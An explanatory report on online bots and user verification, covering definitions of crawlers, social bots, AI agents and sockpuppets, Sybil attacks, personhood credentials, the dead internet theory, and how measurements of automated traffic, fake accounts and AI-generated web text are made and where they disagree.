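# Bots on online platforms and the move towards verified users

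## What is a bot, and what can a platform verify about a user?

A bot is a program that carries out tasks on the internet without a person directing each step. Search engines use bots to read web pages, newspapers use them to post headlines, and fraudsters use them to open accounts in bulk. By several measures, software now sends more requests to websites than people do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also made it cheap to run social media accounts that write much as people do. Platforms, new social networks and governments have responded by asking users for proof, which ranges from only a sign that a human is present to a passport.

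Whether such proof helps depends on what the trouble is, and the word "bot" covers several quite different things.

### Crawlers, social bots, agents and sockpuppets

A web crawler is a program that fetches web pages one after another, usually to index or copy them. It needs no account, and other visitors never see it. The site's owner sees only its requests in the server's records. Automated traffic means all the requests that software makes to websites, whether harmful, useful or on a person's behalf. It is reported as a share of requests, and one crawler can send millions of them, so the figure doesn't measure how many users are machines.

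A social bot is a social media account for which software produces all or most of the posts or reactions. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) collected eighteen definitions from academic work published between 2016 and 2024. Some require that the account imitate a human, some require malice, and one covers any Twitter account that a program controls. Ng and Carley's own definition requires neither imitation nor malice. It covers any automated account that creates, spreads or collects content, or that forms and breaks relationships with other accounts, whatever its owner's purpose. The choice of definition affects how researchers count bots. A broad definition includes automated weather accounts, while one that requires malice makes researchers judge the owner's motives, which an account's posts seldom reveal. Researchers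 call accounts that fall between bot and human "cyborgs". *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues, 2017) explains that a cyborg may be a human who automates some of the posting or a bot that a human manages.

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks such as browsing or posting, often for a person. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes web agents that search, click, scroll and fill in forms. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains how an agent clicks. The code around the model turns the page into text and attaches an identifier to each element, such as a button or a link. The model replies with an instruction, for instance to click element 1582, and the code performs that click in the browser. Other agents work from an image of the page, and the model supplies the screen coordinates. An agent that books a train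 seat for its owner adds to automated traffic, but the booking is for a real customer.

A sockpuppet is usually a false account run by a human who pretends to be someone else. It needs no software beyond a web browser. Stieglitz and colleagues cite earlier research that found that hotels and other businesses post manipulated content to get ahead of their competitors. A hotelier who poses as a guest to praise the hotel's rooms is running a sockpuppet. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), which proposes digital tokens that prove their holder is a person, uses the word for any invented person, including one that an AI system operates. This broader definition reflects a real problem, since the hotelier could have a language model run the account and readers might not notice.

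Everyday complaints about "bots and fakes" mix up three properties: automated, fake and harmful. An account can have any one of them without the others. @CoronaUpdateBot, which Ng and Carley found in their Twitter data, was automated but posted public health information and was neither fake nor harmful. Someone who joins a knitting forum under an invented identity has a fake account, but types every post by hand and may hurt nobody. A man who harasses a journalist from his own phone, under his own name, does harm with a genuine account. Stieglitz and colleagues reviewed 103 papers on social media bots and similarly found that whether a bot imitates people is independent of whether it is meant to do harm. Spam bots that post near-identical messages in bulk are malicious, though nobody mistakes them for people. Some harmless joke-writing bots produce lines that a human might have written, and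 state in their profiles that they are bots.

If a platform tries to get rid of harmful accounts by removing automated ones, it will remove useful bots, such as those that post health bulletins, and leave up harassers who run their accounts by hand.

### One party, many accounts

Harm can also come from accounts that look innocent one by one. Suppose 600 members of a forum vote for a new rule and 400 vote against it. If one opponent controls 300 more accounts, the rule loses by 700 to 600, and no single vote looks odd. Likes, follower counts and review scores can be distorted in the same way, because they also count each account as a person. Ng and Carley cite research on the Arab uprisings of 2011, when bots raised politicians' follower counts, creating a false impression of popularity. Software makes such schemes cheaper, but a patient opponent with some hired help could rig the poll without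 it.

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party gains influence in a system by posing as many users. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, introduced the name. A colleague had suggested it, after the 1973 book *Sybil*, about a woman with multiple personalities. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that one dishonest machine cannot destroy it. This protection fails if those machines are really one machine using several names.

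Douceur asked whether the members of a network could tell, without a central authority, that two names belong to different parties. The only direct way is to set a task that one party could not do alone, such as making every name solve a computing puzzle within a time limit. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with a hundred times that computer's power can answer under a hundred names. A worse problem is that, unless every name takes the test at the same time, the attacker can keep passing it under new names indefinitely.

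Requiring existing members to vouch for new ones does not keep out false identities either. If the network admits anyone whom five members recommend, an attacker who already has five false identities in the network can use them to recommend any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

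Unlike a peer-to-peer network, a social platform is run by a central company. But the company initially knows nothing about the people behind its accounts, so it has to get that information from someone else. Douceur observed that some systems do this implicitly. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, the body that oversees how those addresses are allocated. He warned that an apparently unrelated change by the outside body could then undermine the system's security. A platform that asks for an email address or phone number similarly relies on providers that never promised to limit each person to one. Adler and colleagues judge that neither is scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to two people.

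### What a check can establish

A check on a user can establish that a human is present, that each person is counted only once, that the account belongs to a particular named person, or that the person is above a certain age. Establishing one of these does not automatically establish the others. For example, a birdwatching forum could confirm that a fictional user, Alice Moreau, is human without learning her name or age.

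Suppose the forum wants to know only that a human is present. It gives Alice a puzzle or a liveness check, which tests (with a selfie video, say) that a living person is in front of the camera. If Alice passes, the forum learns that some human completed that step at that moment. It does not learn that she passed the same test last week to open two other accounts, or who writes the posts afterwards, since she may hand the account to an AI agent the same evening. The owner of an automated bulletin could also pass the test without the forum learning that the posts are automated.

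To block Alice's spare accounts, the forum has to make sure it counts each person only once. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a human, without revealing which one, and its stronger forms also show that each person is counted once. Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, a digital token from a trusted issuer, perhaps a government, that gives each person at most one. When Alice joins with hers, the forum learns that she has a valid credential and has not used it there before, so if it bans her, she cannot simply sign up again. The forum identifies her by a code name that works only there. A chess site would see a different code name, and under Adler and colleagues' requirements the two sites could not match them even with the issuer's help.

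The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so if the forum accepts four issuers and Alice qualifies with all of them, she can hold four accounts. That is still far fewer than 300. She could also lend or sell her credential. Adler and colleagues therefore want credentials to expire, or holders to verify themselves again periodically.

Identity verification goes further and ties the account to a particular named person, usually through an official document. Alice photographs her passport, and the forum learns her full name, date of birth and nationality. If she libels another member, the forum can say whom to sue. The forum can also limit her to one account if it compares each new passport with those it has on record, but not if it deletes the photograph and keeps no record. Adler and colleagues object that document checks often establish "who" is acting online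 when the site needs to know only that "a" person is. They add that some of these checks rely on a selfie with a driving licence, which AI tools can fake. A site may therefore have a name on file with no such person behind the account.

An age check can reveal the least about a user. If the forum has a section for adults, it only needs to know that the person is over 18. Adler and colleagues note that an anonymous credential could prove a person's age and nothing more. Alice could then open ten accounts, and all ten would truthfully be listed as over 18. But if the forum checks her age by reading her passport, it learns everything that identity verification would have revealed and uses only her date of birth.

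Whichever of these the forum chooses, it still has to decide what other members see. Alice may show her passport and then post as "marshwren", a pseudonym, which is a lasting name that is not her legal one and under which she can build a reputation. Or the forum may require members to post under their legal names but never check them, in which case a liar can type in a plausible name. People use "real-name rule" both for a requirement to register under one's legal name and for a requirement to display it. Only the first lets Alice register as Alice Moreau and appear as marshwren. The other members then do not know who she is, but the company does, and so would a thief who copied its records. If the forum had learned only that she has no other account there, its records would not contain her legal name.

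### The dead internet theory

The fear that bots have already displaced people online is known as the "dead internet theory". Versions of it circulated on forums such as 4chan from the late 2010s, according to The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?*, and a long 2021 post on a forum called Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe gave it its lasting form. The poster, IlluminatiPirate, claimed that the internet had died in 2016 or early 2017 and was now "empty and devoid of people". According to the post, programs wrote much of what looked human and bots spread it, perhaps with help from influencers paid by corporations allied with the government, in order to control thought and sell products. Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) quotes the post's accusation that the US government was conducting an "artificial intelligence powered gaslighting of the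 entire world population".

The dead-internet theory reached a wide public in September 2021 through an article in The Atlantic, *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True* (Tiffany, 2021). The article began with a run of almost identical tweets, each opening with "i hate texting", from accounts with similar names and pictures. One tweet had more than 48,000 likes. Some Twitter users took the tweets as possible evidence for the theory, but they might equally have come from people copying a successful joke, and a reader scrolling past could not tell which.

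Since then, people have also used the phrase without meaning the conspiracy. Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, reported that Ohanian blamed bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop". Slop here means low-quality generated text, images or video published in bulk, usually for money or attention. In a January 2026 article that his university, UNLV, summarises, the computer scientist Hal Berghel argues that the core of the theory, without the conspiracy, predicted the way generative AI now strengthens disinformation.

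People use the same name for two claims. The conspiracy claim is that some group coordinates the bots to control people. The factual claim is that most activity online is automated. Measurement can test only the factual claim. A finding that bots wrote nine posts in ten would be equally consistent with a government plot and with a million unconnected people each trying to earn a little from advertising. Evidence of a plot would have to come from documents or witnesses. Boing Boing dismissed the government story but thought the part about selling things was close to the truth, because ordinary commerce doesn't need secret coordination.

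The factual claim is also vaguer than it sounds, because "activity" may mean requests to websites, accounts, posts, or the posts that people see. A crawler that reads a million pages overnight adds a million requests but no accounts or posts.

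## How much web traffic is automated?

Nobody can observe the whole web. Each published estimate comes from a company that delivers or protects its customers' websites, so the result depends on who those customers are and what the company counts. Companies usually count HTTP requests, the messages that browsers and other programs send to a website to ask for files.

### The main measurements

Imperva, a security firm owned by the French technology group Thales, put automated traffic at 53% of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024, in its annual *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* breaks this down into 40% from "bad bots", which do things such as testing stolen passwords and copying data in bulk, and 13% from benign automation. Imperva sees only traffic to the sites and applications it defends. TechnologyChecker, a firm that surveys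 the software websites run on, points out in *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) that bots concentrate on this kind of traffic, such as logins and checkouts. The automated share Imperva reports is therefore probably higher than an average website's.

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers web pages and filters out attacks for millions of sites. It reported handling an average of 81 million requests a second in 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025), and it publishes its traffic counts on a public dashboard called Cloudflare Radar. On 3 June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted a chart from Radar and wrote that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026) gave the split as 57.5% automated to 42.5% human. The bot share changes from day to day. *Bots have officially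 overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron, 2026) put it at about 56%, after a high of 62% within the previous week.

Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* describes that figure as a share of requests for HTML pages, the documents that hold a web page's text and layout. Radar also counts all requests, including those for images and other files, and people still make many more of these than bots do. TechnologyChecker's extract from Radar puts bots at 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. The provisional figure for September alone was 36.2%. On 30 September, Cloudflare announced in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half the traffic reaching its customers' sites was automated. That is consistent with its count of HTML page requests but not with its count of all requests.

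Akamai, which runs a similar delivery network, put bots at 42% of web traffic in 2024 and considered 65% of them malicious, according to Thubron. It has also put AI bots at only about 1% of the bot traffic on its network.

HUMAN Security, a firm that sells protection against online fraud, found that traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851% in a year, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. Traffic from scrapers, which copy data from pages, grew by 597%. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which summarises the firm's report, notes that agents remained a tiny percentage of the total. For example, if agents had started at 10 requests in every million, growth of 7,851% would have brought them to only about 800 in a million, or 0.08%. Crawlers that collect text to train AI models still sent 67.5% of the AI-driven traffic.

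| Who measured | What they counted | Period | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva | Traffic to the sites and applications it defends | 2024 | 51% |
| Imperva | The same | 2025 | 53% |
| Akamai | Web traffic on its network | 2024 | 42% |
| Cloudflare | Requests for HTML pages on its network | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | All requests on its network | July to September 2026 | 35.5% |

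### Why Cloudflare has two answers

When someone opens a news article, the browser requests the HTML page and then the photographs, fonts and scripts that the page needs. A crawler that wants only the text can stop after the page. Suppose ten people open one article each, and each visit takes 20 requests, including one for the page. A crawler fetches 15 pages and nothing else. The crawler makes 15 of the 25 page requests, or 60%, but only 15 of the 215 total requests, or 7%.

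Page requests are the useful measure for a publisher who wants to know who opens its articles, but bots' share of page requests is not comparable with their share of all requests. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared Prince's announcement with a figure of 30% from nine months earlier and asked whether bots would reach 90% the following year. The 30% matches Cloudflare's figure for bots' share of all requests in the third quarter of 2025, while Prince's chart covered only pages. Measured the same way both times, bots' share of all requests rose by about five percentage points in a year.

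### How a network decides that a request is automated

A web request normally includes a line of text naming the program that sent it. Some bots identify themselves there, but a fraudster's program can falsely write "Googlebot", the name of Google's crawler. Cloudflare therefore verifies a declared bot by checking either that the request came from an internet address known to belong to the bot's operator or that it carries a cryptographic signature, which nobody can produce without the operator's secret key.

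Most programs never apply for verification, so Cloudflare has to estimate which of the remaining requests are automated. According to Botcrawl, a website about online security, Cloudflare combines signals from the request, checks on the browser, the visitor's behaviour and machine learning into a score from 1 to 99. A low score means that the request is probably automated. The published share of automated traffic includes both requests that look automated and those from verified bots, so it is largely an estimate.

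Those judgements can err in both directions. Bots often pose as ordinary browsers, most often Google Chrome, according to Help Net Security. Those with a good enough disguise are counted as human. Thales can identify only the AI programs that declare themselves or that it detects. Many websites do not stop even simple bots. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that the security firm DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. Some owners may not have minded, but a site that cannot recognise such visitors will count them as readers.

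Detection systems also mistake people for bots. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which these systems misclassified real traffic, producing "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%. A soft block hinders a visitor without refusing access, for example by showing a puzzle instead of the page.

Bot detectors sometimes mistake people for bots and sometimes miss bots, and these errors partly cancel out. If people make 600 of 1,000 requests and bots make 400, the true automated share is 40%. A detector that mistakes 5% of the human requests for bots and misses 20% of the bot requests would count 350 automated requests, or 35%. One that mistakes 15% of the human requests for bots and misses 10% of the bot requests would count 450, or 45%. Without both error rates, readers can't tell whether a published figure is too high or too low.

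A change in how bots are detected can also look like a change in bot traffic. TechnologyChecker found that bots averaged 35.2% of all requests on Cloudflare's network from 1 to 23 September 2026 and 39.6% in the last week of the month. The share jumped on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Bot operators in different countries are unlikely to have all changed their behaviour at once, so TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated. The difference of 4.4 percentage points is more than half of the rise between January and September.

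### Did bots overtake people in June 2026?

Cloudflare's own review of 2025 contradicts the claim that bots first made more requests than people in June 2026. Cloudflare divided requests for HTML pages into those from people, AI bots and non-AI bots, and counted Googlebot separately because it gathers pages for both search and AI training. At the start of 2025, non-AI bots alone made half of all page requests, seven percentage points more than people did. In early June 2025, they led by up to 25 points.

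People later narrowed the gap. From 11 September they sometimes made more page requests than the non-AI bots, and on 2 December they made 47% of requests to the bots' 44%. But that comparison leaves out Googlebot and the AI bots, and with those included, automated requests still came to 53% that day.

PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* gives the average shares of page requests in 2025 as 43.5% for people, 47.9% for non-AI bots, 4.5% for Googlebot and 4.2% for AI bots. Bots therefore made about 56.5% of requests that year, one point below the 57.5% that Prince announced as a historic crossing of the halfway mark. Cloudflare may have separated bots from people slightly differently for the review and for the June chart, so the one-point rise may not reflect a real increase. Even so, Prince's forecast in March 2026 that bots would not pass the halfway mark until 2027 is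 hard to reconcile with his company's data for 2025.

Other sources also put the crossover earlier. Imperva found that bots already made up a majority of traffic in 2024, and Osmonbekov reports that Thales dates the change to 2023. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, technical lead Rynne Whitnah argues that bots have in a sense outnumbered people online for a long time, because search engines and scrapers have always fetched pages in bulk. She calls the June reading a bit of a shift, "but not a seismic one".

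According to Thubron, Prince thought the crossover had happened over the previous few months, rather than in June, and was only now becoming obvious. Thubron adds that Cloudflare's charts do not go back very far, because the company began classifying newer kinds of automated visitor only in 2025. The charts therefore cannot show that this crossover was the first in the internet's history.

### What a count of requests leaves out

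Suppose ten people each load 10 pages of a travel site, and one of them also sends an AI agent that opens 150 pages to compare hotels. Bots then account for 150 of the site's 250 page requests, or 60% of its traffic, even though every visitor is a person or is acting for one. If all ten people sent such an agent, the site would still have ten customers, but the automated share would be 94%.

Prince has similarly said that a person shopping for a camera might visit five websites, while an agent with the same task might visit 5,000. A site's owner cannot easily tell which user an agent is acting for. According to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), agents act for millions of people, but the servers deal only with intermediaries.

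Much of what people do online involves few page requests or none. Cloudflare's page count omits video streaming, mobile apps, gaming and email, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. It also does not measure total data sent. A person may request one page to watch a two-hour film in a browser, and none during an evening in a messaging app. Thubron thinks people still account for most of the time spent watching videos, scrolling through feeds, posting and shopping.

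Stored copies of pages lower the human count further. Whitnah gives the example of AMP, a Google feature that stores web pages and serves them to readers itself, so those readers may never appear in the original site's figures.

National figures are even harder to interpret, because a bot's requests count towards the country where its server is located, regardless of where its owner lives. According to TechnologyChecker, bots made 76.6% of the requests from Singapore and 11.8% of those from Mexico in June 2026. Singapore has many data centres, from which crawlers run, while Mexicans mostly browse on their phones.

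### Who gains from the figures

Imperva, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Akamai all sell protection against bots, so high estimates of automated traffic help their sales. Cloudflare announced in September 2026 that more than half the traffic was automated, and in the same post offered site owners tools to charge bots for access. MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) reported that the company's third-quarter revenue rose 39% from a year earlier to $782.5 million, and attributed the rise to demand for AI security.

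The security blog flyingpenguin accuses Prince of making a sales pitch. Its post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* argues that he left out the lower figure for all requests, which anyone could select on the same page, and presented the figure for HTML pages as a fact about the whole internet. He did, so the claim was false as worded. But Cloudflare would be unlikely to publish the lower figure if it meant to hide it, so "lying" is stronger than the evidence supports.

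The blog also disputes Prince's explanation that agents caused the rise. It says agents are the smallest category in Cloudflare's own data, and that most AI traffic comes from crawlers gathering text to train models. TechnologyChecker's figures for the third quarter of 2026 support this. Cloudflare classed 47.6% of AI crawling as training and only 3.7% as fetching pages at a user's request. That 3.7% is probably too low, since an agent that works through an ordinary browser doesn't have to identify itself. Still, undeclared agents would have to be many times more numerous than declared ones to match the training crawlers.

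Botcrawl makes the opposite complaint, that Cloudflare's bot share is too low. It argues that disguised bots are counted as people, and that bots outnumbered people on many websites long before June 2026. But it doesn't estimate how many bots Cloudflare misses, or weigh them against the people whom detectors mistake for bots. Botcrawl and flyingpenguin could also both be right, since Cloudflare may miss many bots among the requests it examines while people still make most requests when images and other files are counted.

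### What follows for social platforms

The traffic figures measure requests, not the accounts people meet or the posts they read, so they do not establish Osmonbekov's claim that the dead internet theory has become "a measurable fact".

A forum can have a small share of automated requests even when most of its accounts are bots. Suppose ten people load 10 pages each, as before, while one operator runs 20 automated accounts that each send a single request to post a message. Bots make 20 of the 120 requests, or 17%, but hold 20 of the 30 accounts. On the travel site, most requests were automated but all the customers were human. To find out how many of its members are bots, a platform has to count accounts and posts directly.

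The traffic figures are more useful to a platform deciding whom to let in. Blocking all automated traffic would also turn away search engines, which bring in new readers, and agents working for members. But if software makes a third of all requests and more than half of page requests, a platform that admits all of it has to pay to serve pages that no person may ever look at, and cannot treat its page views as a count of readers when it sells advertising.

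## How many social media accounts and posts come from machines?

Estimates of bots on social media come from the platforms and from outside researchers. Platforms' staff examine samples of accounts, using records that outsiders can't see, and the companies report the results to investors and regulators. Researchers run detection software over public posts. The companies usually report 5% or less, while researchers have often found 10% to 20%, and more around elections. Much of the difference comes from what each side counts.

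### What the platforms report

Meta's *Annual Report 2023* estimated that duplicate accounts made up about 10% of Facebook's monthly users and false accounts about 4%. A duplicate account is one that a user keeps in addition to a main account. False accounts included those that Meta believed were meant to break its rules, such as bots and spam accounts, and personal profiles that users had created for a business or a pet. The 4% therefore included accounts run by people, among them spammers who typed their messages by hand.

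Meta stopped publishing Facebook's monthly user figures in 2024. It now estimates the share of people using any of its four apps each day who have only "violating" accounts, meaning those intended to break the rules. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives this share as less than 5% for the last quarter of 2025. The nearest equivalent for late 2023 was 3%, but that was a share of monthly users. Meta says the increase since its previous estimate is due to a change of method.

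The new figure counts people rather than accounts. Meta uses device information, internet addresses and user names to guess which accounts belong to the same person, and does not count a person as violating if at least one of their active accounts is acceptable. If 960 people have one ordinary account each, and another 40 accounts, which Meta cannot link to anybody, send only spam, the violating share is 4%. If one of the 960 then opens 300 fake accounts to swing votes, and Meta links them to him, the share is still 4%, although 340 of the 1,300 accounts are fake. An advertiser can use the estimate to judge roughly how many people are there to see an advertisement, but it is little help in working out how many of the likes under a post are real.

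The trade news site Social Media Today reported that Meta's estimate of the share of fake accounts on Facebook rose from 3% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second. In a report on its work against disinformation in Europe, Meta (2026) put fake accounts at 4% of daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. It also acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. These totals can be high while the share of daily users stays low because they count accounts over the whole quarter. A spammer who opens a new account every morning and loses it every night adds about 90 to a quarter's total, but only one to any day's users.

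According to *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), a paper on the reliability of social media sentiment, Twitter (now X) used to tell investors that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users". These were users to whom it could show advertisements. The count may therefore leave out bots that post through a programming interface and never load an advertisement.

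These figures are probably too low. Both companies sell advertising, so they benefit from a low estimate. Their reviewers also look for names and behaviour that seem fake, so they miss convincing fakes. Meta warns that the true number of violating accounts may differ significantly from its estimate, and that encryption limits what it can see on WhatsApp.

### What outside researchers find

The best-known early estimate, published by Onur Varol and colleagues in 2017, is that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Twitter has since changed owners and many of its rules, and language models have changed what bots can write, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

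Ng and Carley studied about 200 million users who wrote 5 billion tweets between 2018 and 2021. The tweets were about seven events, including the 2020 US election, the coronavirus pandemic and the release of the film *Black Panther*. Ng and Carley used a program called BotHunter to score how likely each account was to be a bot, and counted accounts that scored at least 0.70 as bots. On average, these made up about 20% of the users in an event, but they made up 43% in the US election data.

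The accounts that tweet about a particular event are not a representative sample of Twitter. Suppose a platform has 100 bots and 900 people, and all the bots but only half the people post about an election. A researcher who collects election posts will find 100 bots among 550 accounts, or 18%, even though bots are 10% of the platform's accounts. The 20% and 43% figures therefore describe conversations that attract bot operators, not the whole platform.

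Many studies classify an account as a bot if it scores 0.50 or higher, a threshold that would have raised Ng and Carley's numbers. Their definition of a bot also includes harmless automation, whereas Meta looks for accounts that break its rules.

Ng and Carley report that BotHunter again classed about 20% of users as bots in data from 2023 to 2025, which they take as a sign that it still works. This is weak evidence, because a detector that missed new bots and mistook more people for bots could also arrive at 20%. To test this, they had three language models each write 20 tweets about the coronavirus. The tweets scored 0.69 on average, just under the threshold for a bot. Sixty tweets are too few to settle much, but an account posting similar text could easily pass as human.

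Counting AI-generated profile pictures gives a far smaller number. According to The Decoder's *X accounts with AI-generated photos mostly spread political and financial slop*, German researchers examined nearly 15 million X accounts and found 7,723 with AI-generated portraits, or 0.052%. Their detector recognised only the output of StyleGAN 2, an older image generator. It would miss a portrait from any newer program, as well as every bot with a cartoon, a stolen photograph or no picture, so the 0.052% is almost no help in estimating how many bots X has.

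Reddit users often answer automated replies with "good bot" or "bad bot", and two public websites have tallied these votes. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) covers the 3,389 accounts that had at least ten votes. The number of active bots in this group peaked during the pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced that it would charge for access to its programming interface. Most of these bots were long-lived and useful, and many were open about being bots. Sun and colleagues expect that they missed malicious bots, whose owners may delete them before they collect ten votes, so the fall does not show that Reddit has fewer covert bots.

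Sun and colleagues also show that the number of bot accounts may be a poor guide to how much bots post. Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, has written more than 600 million comments since 2015 and is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in their data together. Ordinary social bots also tend to post more than people. Ng and Carley found that bots tweet more than humans, and *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* cites a set of labelled Twitter accounts in which bots were 43% of the accounts and wrote 52% of the posts. The 43% depends on which accounts the compilers put in the set.

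| Who estimated | Sample | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Facebook's monthly users, late 2023 | Duplicate accounts | About 10% |
| Meta | The same | False accounts, including pets and businesses | About 4% |
| Meta | Daily users of its four apps, late 2025 | People with only violating accounts | Under 5% |
| Ng and Carley | 200 million Twitter users in seven events, 2018–2021 | Accounts that BotHunter scored at 0.70 or more | About 20%; 43% for the US election |
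| The Decoder, on the German study | Nearly 15 million X accounts | Portraits from StyleGAN 2 | 0.052% |

### How detector errors distort the count

Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots. A detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the human accounts. It flags 90 bots and 45 people, so a third of the 135 flagged accounts belong to people. A researcher who reports the flagged share as the bot share will say that 13.5% of accounts are bots, when the true figure is 10%.

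The distortion grows as bots become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts are bots, the same detector flags 9 of them and about 50 of the 990 people. The researcher reports that nearly 6% of accounts are bots when only 1% are, and about five in six of the flagged accounts are human. On a platform with no bots, the detector would still flag 5% of accounts.

A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them. The flagged share is made up of the bots that the detector catches and the people it gets wrong:

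flagged share = detection rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the first example this is (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 8.5 / 85, which is 10%, as it should be.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the flagged share is 20%, as in Ng and Carley's average, the error rates above give a true share of about 18%. If the detector wrongly flagged 15% of people and caught 90% of bots, the true share would be 7%. If it wrongly flagged 2% of people and caught 60% of bots, the true share would be 31%. All three pairs of rates are invented, but none is absurd, and the highest result is more than four times the lowest.

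Researchers cannot safely reuse the detection and false positive rates from a detector's original test. Such tests need accounts already known to be bots or humans, and these tend to be the obvious cases. Bot operators also change their methods, so a detection rate measured in 2018 may be far too high for 2026. If the share of accounts flagged is lower than the false positive rate, the formula that corrects for these errors gives a negative number of bots, which suggests that the false positive rate does not fit the sample.

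Estimates of small shares need the most care because false alarms can make up much of the count. Among 15 million profile pictures, a detector that wrongly flagged one real photograph in 2,000 would produce about 7,500 false alarms, almost as many as the 7,723 accounts that the German researchers found. However, separate evidence indicates that many of those accounts were fake. More than half were created in 2023, the operators sometimes created hundreds within hours, and X had suspended more than half of the accounts nine months later.

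Companies sometimes publish a related measure, precision, which is the share of a detector's flags that are correct. It is 67% in the first example and about 15% in the second, although the detector is the same. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% for enforcement on Facebook in the first half of 2026, so roughly nine actions in every hundred were mistakes. That figure covers all of Meta's rules, and precision for fake accounts alone may be quite different.

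### Generated text on the web

Generated text and automated accounts are different things. A person may paste a chatbot's essay into a post by hand, and a bot may only repost journalism written by people. Text detectors look for word choices and sentence patterns common in language models' output, and they do not show whether a person or a bot posted the text.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram v3, a commercial detector, classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The study used monthly samples of web pages, from August 2022 to May 2025, taken from the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of websites. It used the oldest stored copy of each page, to get close to the date of publication, and ran the longest paragraph through the detector if it was in English and had at least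 100 words.

The detector probably produced few false positives among these pages, because it found almost no AI text in pages from the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That is better evidence than Dolezal and colleagues' own test of text length, which used 20 human and 20 generated texts for each length and could easily have missed a false positive rate of 2% or 3%. However, the 35% includes "AI-assisted" pages, so it could include a page that a shopkeeper wrote herself and asked a chatbot to tidy up.

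*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), sampled English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that software compiles by visiting websites about once a month. Of 10,000 pages in the July 2026 crawl, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. The crawl includes pages written before ChatGPT's release. Among pages with a publication date after the release, the share was 35%.

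That matches Dolezal and colleagues' result, but the match is limited confirmation. According to Pew Research Center's notes on its method, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and they are not a random selection. Both teams also used detectors from the same company, so the two results may share the same errors. Pew compared the free detector it used with the company's commercial one and found that they agreed on 96% of pages. But most pages are human-written, and two detectors that each flagged about 5% of pages at random would agree about 90% of the time.

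Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) also used Common Crawl in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, but got a much higher figure. They examined 5.1 million pages in all languages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their statistical model applies the same idea as the formula above. It estimates false positives from pages published before 2022 and missed cases from texts of known origin, and lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of website.

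Pew's estimate of 10% and Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% come from the same archive, one month apart. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removes login screens and menus, while Pew mentions no minimum in its account of its method. Pew also reported the share of pages that its detector flagged, without adjusting for generated pages that it missed. These differences probably account for much of the gap, but neither team has measured how much. Visokay and colleagues state a margin of less than one percentage point around their 24%. The real uncertainty is surely wider, because their corrected model still finds AI text on 0.8% to 4.9% of pages from 2019, depending on the type of site, when hardly any AI text can have existed.

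Estimates of how fast AI text is growing also differ. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. But The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite found a plateau in the share of new articles that are AI-generated. That share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% in the second year, and it has stayed near 50% since about January 2025.

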